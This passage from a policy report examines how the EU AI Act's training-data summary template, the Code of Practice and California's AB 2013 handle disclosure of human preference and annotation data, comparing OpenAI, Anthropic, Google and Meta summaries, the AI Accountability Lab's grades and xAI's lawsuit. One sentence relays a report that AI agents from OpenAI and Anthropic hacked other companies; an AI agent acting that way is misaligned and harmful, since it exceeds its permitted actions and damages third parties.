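If a developer pays a data company for 50,000 comparisons, two sections of the Template could apply. Section 2.2.2 covers private datasets from third parties, and Section 2.6 covers labeling that the developer commissioned. When categories overlap, developers must report the dataset only in the "most relevant category". Section 2.6 seems the better fit for work done to order, and Section 2.2.2 for a ready-made dataset that the vendor sells to several customers. But because Section 2.6 is for data that fit nowhere else, a developer could argue that everything from a vendor belongs in Section 2.2.2. It could then report "private text data, mainly in English" without disclosing that people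 made the comparisons.

The rule causes a similar problem with the chatbot conversations that Katya graded, which seemed to come from real users. If a developer reported them as user data under Section 2.4, the public would learn that it had trained on conversations but not that paid strangers had read and scored them. Under Section 2.6, the developer might mention the paid graders and say little about the users.

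Article 53(1)(d) covers content used to train the general-purpose model. In classic RLHF, human preference comparisons train only the reward model, so a developer could claim that the comparisons were not used to train the model it sells. Developers that use direct preference optimization could not make this claim, because that method has no reward model.

The argument is probably wrong even for RLHF. The notice covers alignment, and Section 2.6 expressly mentions human data from reinforcement learning, which would mean little if it excluded the comparisons used to train a reward model. Under Section 2.5, the developer may also have to describe the training data of another AI model whose outputs train the main one, where this prevents "circumvention of the disclosure obligations", and a reward model is arguably such a model. However, neither the Article nor the notice mentions reward models,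 and the AI Office could clarify the point by adding a sentence.

New rounds of preference data may also go unreported in a summary. A developer that continues to train its model on more data must update the summary every six months, or sooner after a significant change, but only if the new data change the summary's required content. A statement such as "Paid contractors compared answers" would still be true after the tenth round, even if the developer had reversed its rule on medical questions since the first.

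The Template also has no field for how many people annotated the data, where they live, what instructions they followed, how often they agreed or what they earned. A developer may add such facts voluntarily in the boxes for additional comments. The notice lists the interests that the summary should serve: copyright and other intellectual property, data protection and consumer rights, non-discrimination and cultural diversity, scientific research, and fair competition. It does not mention the working conditions of the people who produce the data. The list does include researchers who want to evaluate a model's limitations, and they would have good reasons to ask about annotators' instructions and agreement rates.

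### How the Commission balanced trade secrets

The Template requires more detail about some sources than others, for reasons given in paragraphs 17 to 22 of the notice. The European Commission required specific details only where people need them to exercise their rights meaningfully. It otherwise protected commercially sensitive information, including exactly how developers curate their data and train their models.

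How much developers must disclose depends on the source of the data. They can say little about licensed data, since the rightsholders signed the contracts and already know about the use. They don't have to name private datasets that are not publicly known. They must say more about public datasets, which are not secret, and about scraped websites, whose owners may not know that anyone copied them. The requirements for user data and synthetic data are minimal. Developers also don't have to reveal the mix of sources, because doing so might help a competitor copy the model.

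None of these paragraphs discusses human-labeled data, so the Commission's reasons for requiring only a narrative in Section 2.6 can only be inferred. The argument about licensed data does not apply well to annotation, because a publisher that licenses its archive knows which company bought it, while annotators such as Katya may not know whose model they are training. The protection for training methods applies better, because annotators' instructions reveal what a developer wants from its model. That could justify keeping Rule 12 out of the summary, but it is a weaker reason for leaving out the number of annotators or the languages they spoke.

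### What the Open Future blueprint would have required

Open Future, a digital-policy think tank, and the Mozilla Foundation proposed a more demanding template more than a year before the Commission published its own. Their blueprint, by Warso and colleagues, treated data that workers create specifically for a model as a separate source. It would have required developers to explain how they annotated and labeled their data and kept the labels reliable. Developers who used crowdsourcing would also have had to publish their criteria for recruiting annotators, the specific task they gave them, and how they evaluated the work.

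| | Commission's Template | Open Future's blueprint |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Names those above 3 percent | Names all, with each one's share of the total |
| Scraped domains | Top 10 percent, less for smaller companies | Top 5 percent or 100,000, with weights |
| Annotation | A narrative with no set contents | Methods and quality checks |
| Annotators | No question | Recruitment criteria and task, if crowdsourced |
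| Pay | No question | No question |

Under the blueprint, the developer in the earlier example would have had to name the preference dataset and state its share, which is 0.002 percent if the total is 5 trillion tokens. A reader could then have looked up the records. But a developer that hired doctors or lawyers directly could skip the questions about annotators by saying that it had not crowdsourced anything. The only wording that covers annotators' instructions is "the specific task they were given," which might mean a sentence or the whole rulebook.

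The think tank and the Commission disagreed mainly about trade secrets. Warso and colleagues accepted that developers need to protect them, but objected to developers using them as a "blanket justification" for withholding information that people have legitimate reasons to know. They thought a detailed summary could help smaller companies compete on more equal terms without exposing confidential information. The Commission was willing to make developers publish a long list of websites, but not the proportions of data in their training mix. It chose the less demanding option on annotation without explaining why.

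### What regulators and business customers can see

The Act also requires developers to prepare documents that it does not require them to publish. Under Article 53(1)(a), developers must keep technical documentation and provide it to the AI Office and national authorities on request. Under Article 53(1)(b), they must give a shorter set of information to downstream providers, the companies that build their own AI systems on the model. Annex XI lists the minimum contents of the technical documentation, and Annex XII lists those of the information for downstream providers.

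Neither Annex XI nor Annex XII mentions labeling. *Annex 11 Technical Documentation Referred to in Article 53(1), Point (a)*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, covers the data's type and origin, the number of data points, and how the developer obtained, selected and curated them. It also covers training methods and "what the model is designed to optimise for", which could include the goals of preference training. Developers of models with systemic risk must also describe adaptations such as alignment and fine-tuning. On data, the European Commission's *Annex XII*, the list for downstream providers, covers only type, origin and curation methods.

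The European Commission's *Annex IV*, the equivalent list for high-risk systems, includes "labelling procedures (e.g. for supervised learning)". The maker of software that screens job applicants may therefore have to document how people labeled its training data, but the annexes contain no such requirement for the developer of the chatbot model inside that software.

The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) narrows this gap with a Model Documentation Form that companies can use to meet their duties under both annexes. One item on the form covers the "methods and resources used to annotate data", along with how the developer obtained and selected its data and how it generated synthetic data. The recommended length for the whole item is 300 words. "Resources" might include annotators and what they cost, but the form does not define the word.

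Another item, on the training process, comes with a sample answer about an imaginary model that was post-trained "on a dataset of human preferences for 10 epochs", meaning ten passes through the data. The sample leaves out whose preferences these were and what instructions those people followed, so a developer that copied its level of detail would reveal little even to the regulator.

| Document | Who can see it | What it covers on labeling |
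|---|---|---|
| Public summary | Everyone | A narrative on human-labeled data; the AI models that gave feedback |
| Annex XI documentation | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Not mentioned; training methods and data selection |
| Annex XII information | Downstream providers | Not mentioned; data type, origin and curation |
| Model Documentation Form | Depends on the item | Annotation methods and resources, for authorities only |

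Downstream providers do not see the items on annotation or the training process. The item on the languages and regions in the data is also for authorities only, though the public summary has its own field for languages. A company building the Polish-language hospital assistant from the first section would learn from the form whether the developer used web pages, user data or synthetic data, but not whether any Polish speakers had judged the answers.

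However, it could ask the developer, because developers that sign the code promise to give downstream providers the extra information they need to understand a model's capabilities and limitations, normally within 14 days. This seems to cover whether Polish speakers judged the answers, but the developer can still invoke its trade secrets.

The AI Office has more power to obtain information. According to Oliver and Bommasani, it must state the legal basis and purpose of each request and may ask only for what is strictly necessary for its tasks. It must also keep the answers confidential and secure. Within those limits, it can request information that is not on the form, so it could presumably demand the annotators' instructions if it needed them to investigate a model. Companies that have not signed the code must find another way to show that they comply, and they could argue that Annex XI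 does not require them to describe annotation.

Developers of open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from both annexes. Of these documents, the Act requires them to produce only the public summary, so if its narrative omits the annotators, the AI Office has no confidential file to check for them.

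## What do the published EU summaries say about human feedback?

In their public summaries, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta confirm that people helped to produce the training data, but disclose very little about those people or their work. Anthropic and Google mention preference data by name, while OpenAI and Meta use vaguer words. None of them states how many people judged the model's answers, where they lived, what instructions they followed or what they earned. The Template doesn't call for those facts, so leaving them out is probably lawful. It does call for a description of human-labeled data, and the companies' answers on that point are harder to defend.

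### From four summaries to eighty

For most of the first year, the largest developers published no summaries. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) criticized OpenAI, Google and Mistral for launching models in the EU with only a few sentences about training data in other documents. Mistral listed public, licensed, synthetic and user data but did not mention paid annotators.

In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz looked for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found none. They found four from smaller developers and a similar document from Microsoft. OpenAI and Google had told the news site Euractiv that they were working on understanding the requirements. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), Blankvoort and colleagues replied that if small teams could complete the form, well-funded companies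 could too.

The large developers followed in the weeks before August 2, when the AI Office gained the power to enforce the rule. By August 7, the AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin where Blankvoort and Pandit work, had counted 39 summaries (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). The lab complained that the summaries were very hard to find. OpenAI, for example, had put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act, away from its model documentation.

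The AI Accountability Lab tracks and grades the summaries on its website, *GPAI Training Transparency*, which listed 80 of them in early December 2026. In August, MiniMax was the only Chinese developer with a summary, but ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek now have them too. The lab also has a preliminary list of 46 models that it thinks need a summary and don't have one. That list appears to include Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, even though Google's summary covers it by name. It has no models from Alibaba or Moonshot, even though the lab criticized both Chinese companies in August for not having summaries.

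### What four large developers wrote

Two of the four summaries compared here were on time. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated one day before the model's launch, and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is dated the day of the launch. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, and its first version came out about eight months after Gemini 3 Pro. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Muse Spark is a second version, from three months after launch.

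| Section of the Template | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | Google, Gemini 3 Pro family | Meta, Muse Spark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 Overall data | "human-generated text" | "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" | "human-preference data" in post-training | Data "curated and enriched by external vendor networks and Meta personnel" |
| 2.2.2 Other private data from third parties | Data from "a diverse set of domains and contexts" | Datasets covering "diverse domains and content types" | Educational materials, scientific reasoning and mathematics | The same sentence as in 1.3 |
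| 2.4 User data | Interactions with products such as ChatGPT and Codex | Chats and coding sessions, including those of users who click feedback buttons; employees' use of internal models | Data from Google products, such as chats with Gemini Apps | "1st party services like Facebook and Instagram" |
| 2.5 Synthetic data | Output of GPT-5.4, 5.5 and 5.6, and of unnamed internal and third-party models | Output of unnamed language, vision and speech models | Output of the Gemini 3 family and unnamed internal models | "ideal responses", "golden training datasets" and image captions from unnamed models |
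| 2.6 Other sources | Data that OpenAI and its vendors create, some with "experienced professionals" | "acquired physical texts" | Data from business operations or "directly from its workforce" | No other sources |

### Preference data without a source

Anthropic is the most direct about having used preference data, but it doesn't explain in its summary where the data came from. It listed the data under both text and images in Section 1.3. Under the Template, human labels and human feedback belong in Section 2.6, but Anthropic mentioned only physical texts there, presumably books.

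A possible innocent explanation is that the summary includes all of Anthropic's preference data under headings that don't identify it. Anthropic could have reported any comparisons it bought from data companies as private datasets under 2.2.2. Preferences from users or employees would belong in 2.4, and those from an AI judge in 2.5.

On a critical reading, Anthropic left its annotators out of the section meant for them. If it used crowd workers for Claude Opus 5, as its system card said it did for earlier models, readers would expect them in Section 2.6. Listing them in Section 2.2.2 would be defensible, but that section is for describing the nature of the content, and "diverse domains and content types" is so general that it could equally describe a collection of medical scans.

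Google also named human-preference data in Section 1.3, using nearly the same words as its model card for Gemini 3 Pro. Its description in Section 2.6 repeats the card's line about business operations and Google's workforce. The compulsory form therefore added nothing about human feedback to what Google had published voluntarily eight months earlier.

Google's summary also covers a family of models, including seven it names besides Gemini 3 Pro. One is a live audio model and two generate images. These presumably needed different comparisons from a text model, but the summary gives one description for all of them. The AI Accountability Lab objected that sharing one summary makes it hard to determine which data Google used for which model, and noted that Anthropic and Mistral publish separate summaries for models in the same family.

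### Vendors who "create" or "enrich" data

OpenAI used Section 2.6 as the Template intends, and came closest to describing the people involved. It wrote that it had worked with experienced professionals to "create data" representing "real-world knowledge work". This could describe projects like Katya's at Mercor, but "create data" could mean writing an ideal answer, comparing two answers, or building a checklist for an AI grader. The words "preference" and "feedback" do not appear in the summary.

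OpenAI may have chosen a general verb because its vendors do all of these things, and a precise one would have been misleading. It may also have wanted to avoid revealing how much it still depends on human comparisons. However, it could have listed the main kinds of work in the same box without disclosing their proportions.

Meta wrote that vendors and its own staff had "curated and enriched" the data, then answered no when asked whether it used sources other than those in Sections 2.1 to 2.5. These statements can both be true, because Meta may regard annotation as something it does to data, so that a labeled Facebook post is still user data and a labeled dataset from a vendor is still third-party data. Meta also lists "ratings", cleaning and filtering as curation methods in the part of the form on removing illegal content, which supports this interpretation.

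A comparison of two answers is a new record, not an enrichment of an existing document, and the Template's examples for 2.6 include data that people generate for reinforcement learning. Meta's "no" was therefore wrong if it collected such comparisons for Muse Spark and reported them nowhere else, but it could be right if Meta used only AI judges. Meta had disclosed far more about the human comparisons it used for Llama 2.

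Meta did specify that AI models wrote "ideal responses" for training. This is a small piece of evidence for the shift towards AI-written answers that Lambert describes.

None of the four summaries mentions AI feedback, although Section 2.5 covers it. The companies may have counted AI judgments as ordinary synthetic data, since the section doesn't require a breakdown. But Anthropic and Meta also didn't name the models that generated their synthetic data, although the Template requires names for general-purpose models on the market. Readers of Anthropic's summary therefore can't tell whether another company's chatbot helped judge Claude's answers.

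### Thumbs and conversations

Anthropic revealed more than the others about feedback from users. According to Anthropic, if a user gives feedback with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, their chats and coding sessions may become training data, within the limits of its terms and the law. Anthropic does not make clear whether the click itself is used as a rating in training. It may also use data from employees who work with unreleased versions of its models, and some of this data could be preferences.

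The yes-or-no answers about user data are not comparable between companies. OpenAI answered no when asked whether it trained on user interactions with "the AI model" and yes for its other products, while Anthropic and Meta answered yes to both. OpenAI probably took "the AI model" literally to mean GPT-6 Astra, which the public could not have used before it launched, though people had used earlier models through ChatGPT. A reader who saw only the first answer might wrongly conclude that OpenAI doesn't train on its users' chats.

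### Why the answers are so vague

Trade secrets are one possible reason, though a stronger one for withholding details of preference data than of web text. Open Future argued that a properly completed summary would reveal no meaningful secrets, because all the major developers pre-train on much the same public material. In its view, the companies were waiting for someone else to publish first, and perhaps didn't want to admit how similar their data were. This argument doesn't apply to preference data, which differ from company to company, so a competitor would learn more from a detailed account of OpenAI's vendors than from a list of websites.

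Still, that is a reason to withhold details such as the exact mix of tasks. It doesn't explain why a company that lists "preference data" in one box can't say in another whether the data came from people or models.

Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, doubts that longer answers would help much. He observes that companies still haven't disclosed how they acquired and labeled their datasets, and he borrows the term "transparency theater" for their published statements. But he thinks a fuller inventory would have the same basic defect, because it wouldn't explain why the developer chose that data. He argues that developers make these decisions piecemeal and later document them as an orderly process. For preference data, many of the reasons are in the instructions. If Anthropic had written that 300 contractors in Kenya compared 2 million answers (an invented example),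 readers would know much more about its data labor but still nothing about Rule 12.

### How the AI Accountability Lab grades summaries

The AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology* shows why it would be a mistake to use the lab's grades to rank developers on human feedback, although those grades are the only systematic comparison of the summaries so far.

An evaluator answers up to 242 questions about a summary, such as whether the developer gave a contact address. Each answer scores 1 if the information is sufficient, 0.5 if partly sufficient and 0 if not. The evaluator multiplies this score by a weight from 1 to 25, based on how important the researchers think the question is. A correctly formatted date is worth 1 point, and a list of the main websites scraped is worth 25. A second person then checks the work, and Blankvoort and colleagues recorded no disagreements between evaluator and checker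 in the first five evaluations.

Every question belongs to one of six dimensions. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up the mark for transparency, and accessibility and comprehension make up the mark for usefulness. The lab skips questions that don't apply and calculates the score as a percentage of the points available. A summary needs 95 percent for an A+, 80 for a B+, 60 for a C+ and 50 for a C. Anything below 25 is an F.

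The first five results, from January 2026, were mostly good:

| Model and developer | Transparency | Usefulness | Transparency in Sections 2.5 and 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, Swiss AI Initiative | 92.90% (A) | 97.14% (A+) | 100% |
| Bielik v3 11B Instruct, SpeakLeash | 88.02% (B+) | 71.11% (C+) | 100% |
| Bria 3.2, Bria AI | 86.97% (B+) | 94.74% (A) | 100% |
| SmolLM3-3B, Hugging Face | 82.50% (B+) | 86.01% (B+) | 60% |
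| Phi-4, Microsoft | 33.30% (D) | 24.54% (F) | 8.89% |

Microsoft did not label its document as a public summary, and the researchers were unsure whether the company intended it as one. When asked whether it had used public data, Microsoft replied that it follows the laws on personal information. SmolLM3 lost marks in the last column because Hugging Face left out a field on synthetic data and put the information in the next field.

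Apertus probably got a perfect score in the last column because it had no human feedback to describe in these two sections. The researchers marked usefulness there as not applicable, which suggests that Apertus answered no to both. Those answers may be accurate, because an open project can train on public preference datasets and report them in Section 2.1. But they weaken the argument that large companies could easily do what the small teams did. Bria AI also had little to report, because it trained only on licensed data, for which the Template requires very little detail. The small teams showed that the form is manageable, but a company with dozens of batches of comparisons from several vendors would have more to explain.

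By December, the AI Accountability Lab had graded 64 summaries. For transparency, 46 of them had a C+ or a C. Thirteen had a B+ or better, and none of those came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or Microsoft. These are the grades for the models discussed here and for several others from well-known developers:

| Developer | Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss AI Initiative | Apertus | A | A+ |
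| Hugging Face | SmolLM3-3B | B+ | B+ |
| NVIDIA | Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | B | C+ |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | C | C |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ |
| Meta | Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |

### Working through Claude Opus 5's marks

The AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives Anthropic's summary 56.45 percent for transparency and 48.92 percent for usefulness. Its transparency score was highest for data processing, at 90 percent, and lowest for private data, at 34.69 percent. The private data score matters here because that data may include vendors' comparisons. The weights imply that Anthropic got 16 of the 80 points for the completeness of its description, all of them just for providing one. It got none for the nature or languages of the content.

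The lab gives a single mark for Sections 2.5 and 2.6, so there is none for human feedback alone. Anthropic's 51.21 percent can be broken down by applying the lab's percentages to the weights of the questions:

| Dimension | Points available | Anthropic's points |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 65 | 17 |
| Completeness | 47 | 14.5 |
| Consistency | 6 | 6 |
| Correctness | 47 | 47 |
| Total | 165 | 84.5 |

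Anthropic apparently received no points for the clarity and completeness of its information about AI models because it named none of them. Its sentence about physical texts, which were probably books, received about 42.5 of a possible 51 points. That was about half of Anthropic's points in the part of the form that covers human feedback.

The full marks for correctness are assumed, because outsiders can't inspect the data. The AI Accountability Lab treats answers as accurate unless the summary contradicts itself, and plans to revise marks if an answer turns out to be false. Without the 47 assumed points, Anthropic would have 37.5 out of 118, or 32 percent.

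One of the lab's questions is whether Section 2.6 is consistent with the rest of the summary and with other documents about the model. The lab could have used it to penalize Anthropic for mentioning preference data in one section and giving no clear source for the data in another, but the question is worth only 3 points, and Anthropic got all of them.

### What the marks reward

Meta lost no transparency points for failing to explain its vendors' work on human feedback. The AI Accountability Lab's *Muse Spark* (2026) gives Meta 18 out of 114 points (15.79 percent) for transparency in Sections 2.5 and 2.6, and all the lost points concern AI models. Meta's "no" in 2.6 got full marks and also removed the 51 points for a description from the possible total.

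The AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5* (2026), which grades an earlier model than GPT-6 Astra, gives OpenAI 92.73 percent for the same two sections. The evaluator's comments on these sections are all about synthetic data. OpenAI scored 68.5 points more than Anthropic on the two sections, but 60 of those points come from its better answers about AI models.

For user data, Meta got 86.36 percent for transparency after naming Facebook and Instagram. Anthropic explained the role of the feedback buttons but got 45.45 percent because it didn't list the products that supplied the data. The lower mark is fair by the lab's standards, since the Template asks for products, but Anthropic's answer is far more informative about how a user's reaction can affect what ends up in training.

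Some grades are less certain because of how the method treats optional fields. Blankvoort and colleagues wrote that they count these fields as mandatory to reward developers who volunteer more, so a company can lose points for omitting something the law doesn't require. The lab seems to have relaxed this rule, because Claude Opus 5's totals exclude the blank comment boxes, but the totals still include 16 points for "any other relevant information" about private datasets.

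The overall score also depends on how the sections are combined. The paper describes it as an average of the section scores, but the website pools all the points, so sections with heavily weighted questions count for more. Averaging would raise Claude Opus 5's usefulness score from 48.92 to 58.95 percent and its grade from D+ to C.

The grades are still a reasonable guide to how fully a company has completed the form, and anyone can check them using the published weights. The lab designed them mainly to help people exercise rights such as copyright, so websites and crawlers count heavily. Readers who want to know about human feedback have to read the summaries.

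### What the AI Office has asked for

The European Commission's first formal questions about training data concerned copyright. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, from August 26, 2026, reports that the Commission asked more than 30 AI companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. According to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, it contacted developers that had not published the summary form or had not answered informal questions about copyright. A company that had published a vague summary and answered those questions may therefore have received no request.

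Virkkunen did not name the recipients. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them. A company that ignores a formal request can expect a second request and then a fine.

The Commission also sent questions about security and risk to some developers of the most advanced models, and these subjects have attracted more attention since. *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (Borak, 2026) had reported that the AI Office was likely to begin with safety and security. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked other companies. The AI Office briefed an advisory forum on its enforcement on November 16, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter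 #115* (Uuk, 2026).

In early December, the AI Accountability Lab said, citing Euractiv, that the AI Office was investigating whether developers comply with the duty to publish summaries. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, says the office has opened a reporting channel for companies that build on other developers' models. The company making the Polish-language hospital assistant could use the channel to complain about an uninformative summary.

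The AI Office could clear up most of the uncertainty about these four summaries by asking each company where on the form it reported comparisons by paid annotators. Anthropic might point to Section 2.2.2, and Meta might reply that it had none. The answers would be confidential, but the office could then tell developers which section to use, which would make the next round of summaries easier to compare.

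## What do laws in California, China and elsewhere require?

California requires developers to tell the public what types of labels their training datasets contain, but leading companies have described these labels in a few words or not at all. China requires developers to write rules for annotators, train them, check their work and explain the rules to inspectors. It doesn't require developers to tell the public anything about annotation.

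### California's twelve items

California enacted Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) in September 2024, with a first deadline of January 1, 2026. Under *Civil Code section 3111*, the developer of a generative AI system must post documentation about its training data on its website before making the system available to Californians, even for free. The law covers systems released since January 1, 2022, and has no general exemption for small companies or open models. Developers must meet the requirement again for each substantial modification, which can include retraining or fine-tuning, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

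The documentation must include a "high-level summary" of the datasets that covers at least 12 items. The last column of this table shows how a developer could answer for an invented set of comparisons like Annotator 4471's.

| | What the law asks for | A possible answer about preference data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sources or owners of the datasets | The vendor whose annotators made the comparisons |
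| 2 | How the datasets further the system's purpose | They teach the model when to help and when to refuse |
| 3 | Number of data points, in ranges if preferred | 50,000 to 200,000 comparisons |
| 4 | Types of data points; for labeled datasets, the types of labels | A choice between two answers, and how strong the preference was |
| 5 | Whether copyright, trademark or patent protects any of the data, or all of it is in the public domain | Some prompts contain copyrighted text |
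| 6 | Whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets | Bought |
| 7 | Whether they include personal information | Yes, in users' prompts |
| 8 | Whether they include aggregate consumer information | No |
| 9 | Any cleaning, processing or other modification, and its purpose | Removal of careless annotators' work |
| 10 | When the data were collected, and whether collection continues | Since March 2025, ongoing |
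| 11 | When the developer first used the datasets | June 2025 |
| 12 | Whether development involved synthetic data generation | Yes, a model wrote the answers |

Only item 4 mentions labels. A developer that answered it for each dataset would reveal whether its annotators picked between answers, rated single answers or marked them as unsafe. The EU's form has no equivalent question. Item 3 could also produce a more useful number than the EU's very wide size ranges. However, the law doesn't define "data point", so one comparison might count as one choice, two answers or a thousand tokens.

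None of the 12 items requires a developer to disclose annotators' instructions, number, location or pay. The wording also lets a developer withhold its vendors' names, because item 1 requires sources "or" owners, and a company that commissioned the comparisons could name itself as the owner. The law does not clearly require separate answers for each dataset either. A developer could report its web text and its preference data as one total, and 100,000 comparisons would be too small a share of it to notice.

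AB 2013 covers post-training, because Section 3110 of the code defines training to include testing, validating and fine-tuning. The required summary must also cover datasets used in a system's "development", which makes it harder to argue that comparisons of model outputs don't count because they trained only the reward model. The law's coverage of AI feedback is less certain. Section 3110 defines synthetic data generation as using seed data to create artificial data with similar statistical characteristics, and an AI judge's verdict doesn't obviously fit that definition.

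The law exempts systems whose sole purpose is either security and integrity or operating aircraft in the national airspace. It also exempts systems developed for national security, military or defense purposes that are available only to a federal entity.

AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own. According to Popular AI, a state Assembly committee identified California's Unfair Competition Law as a likely means of enforcement, and the state's Justice Department has requested money to monitor compliance. The Unfair Competition Law allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, which is almost nothing for a company like OpenAI, but the total for a missing summary would depend on how a court counted violations.

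### What companies have published under AB 2013

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all of the company's systems in under 300 words. It mentions annotation only in a list of sources, which includes information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate." OpenAI does not describe any labels and refers readers to its system cards for more, but the GPT-5 card contains nearly the same half-sentence about human trainers.

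Anthropic gives more detail in its California statement, which lists text, images, human preference data, and safety and adversarial data, as Johnston reports in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* Anthropic also says that it collects data from "data labeling services" on an ongoing basis. In its EU summary for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic mentioned preference data but didn't say whether people or models supplied the preferences. The California statement partly fills that gap, but it is older than Opus 5, so it doesn't show what Anthropic did for that model. It also lists human preference data only as a type of data, without giving the types of labels.

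Johnston argues that Anthropic's statement falls short of the law's minimum. For example, Anthropic gave the size of its data as "billions of tokens", when Meta had trained a 2024 model on 15 trillion. Anthropic referred readers to its system cards for collection dates, but Johnston found none in the card for Claude Opus 4.7. He also ran the statement through an AI detector, which classified all of it as AI-generated. Even so, he considers it longer and in many respects more detailed than the others he compared, including OpenAI's and xAI's.

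Anthropic describes annotation better in a notice about privacy. It explains there that a model generates several responses to a prompt and that human reviewers evaluate them for qualities such as helpfulness, safety and accuracy. Since the company has already published this description, it could presumably include it in its answer to item 4.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a limited statement on December 30, 2025. Popular AI describes it as naming broad groups of sources, such as public internet data and third-party material. Google had apparently published nothing by mid-January. In Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), dated January 16, the law firm discussed statements from OpenAI and Anthropic and noted the lack of any from other developers. It had evidently missed xAI's, so it could have missed others. Goodwin expected many companies to copy the first two, which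 would make a brief mention of human trainers the norm.

The EU and California rules have led the same companies to disclose different bits of information. OpenAI disclosed in the EU that vendors and experienced professionals create some of its data, but left both out of its California statement. Anthropic mentioned labeling services in California but not in its EU summary. Anyone studying human feedback at either company needs to read both disclosures.

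### xAI's lawsuit

The day before it published its statement, xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. It called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In January it asked the court for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped the state from enforcing the law against it during the case. Judge Jesus Bernal denied the request on March 4, 2026.

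xAI first had to show that it faced a real risk of enforcement, and it succeeded. PPC Land (2026) reports that the judge relied on two facts: xAI plainly wanted to disclose nothing further, and California would not promise to leave it alone. The company then lost on all three of its constitutional arguments, at least for the time being.

The trade-secret argument rests on the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property without compensation. xAI says that its choice of datasets is a trade secret, and therefore property, and that forced publication destroys it. Bernal accepted that datasets could be trade secrets in principle. But a company has to identify its secrets, and xAI had written mostly about the industry in general. It had not alleged that its own datasets were unique, unusually large or small, or cleaned in a distinctive way, and it had conceded that many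 AI companies' datasets overlap.

Preference data might give a company a stronger case on this point, because each developer collects its own and could describe exactly how its data differs from others'. But the most valuable part is probably the annotators' instructions, which AB 2013 doesn't require developers to disclose. A court could reasonably doubt that describing the data as "choices between two answers" reveals a secret, since developers have described the method publicly since 2019.

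The second argument concerns free speech. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them, and the outcome depends largely on which test a court applies. xAI wants strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show that the law is closely fitted to a compelling interest. Commercial speech gets less protection, and Bernal decided that the summaries probably qualify because they help people choose between products. Bernal therefore applied an intermediate test, which requires California to show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary.

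xAI doubted that consumers would get any value from the disclosures. The judge replied that this "strains credulity", in a passage quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). His example was a consumer who wants to know whether a model learned from certain medical data. Still, he thought evidence might later show that high-level summaries are of limited use. He found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on speech, which is less than the likelihood it needed.

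xAI also claimed that California was trying to influence what its models say by exposing the data behind them. Bernal found nothing in the law to support this. The phrase about biased data that xAI quoted came from the California Labor Federation, a supporter of the bill. The claim might be harder to dismiss if a state demanded annotators' instructions. "Prefer safe, practical help to a refusal" is a company's opinion about how a chatbot should behave, and a court might hesitate to treat a duty to publish it like a duty to report the number of comparisons.

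xAI's third argument was that the law is too vague to follow, because it does not define "dataset" or "data point" and its list of 12 items is open-ended. The judge observed that xAI used "dataset" throughout its own complaint without difficulty. He did not decide whether data used in "training" differs from data used in "development", a question that matters for reward models.

### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026) reports in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. California answered in July that the summaries are factual statements about a product, that they help people assess where a system's biases might come from, and that xAI still hadn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish. In its reply in September, xAI argued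 that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect.

Outside groups supported the state. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), joined by 28 scholars and civil society groups, compared the summary to an ingredient label and stressed that developers don't have to hand over datasets, algorithms or source code. The Knight Institute, in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), argued that courts should apply a relaxed test to laws that promote accurate information about products.

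The judges heard the appeal on November 18, 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI, and the duty to publish remains in force. The judges will decide only whether xAI gets temporary relief. The constitutional questions will then go back to Bernal, who has paused his part of the case.

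California's defense of AB 2013 in court may make the law harder to enforce. The state has told the court that the law calls only for high-level descriptions. If the state later accused OpenAI of saying too little about its labels, OpenAI could cite that statement.

### Federal bills and other state laws

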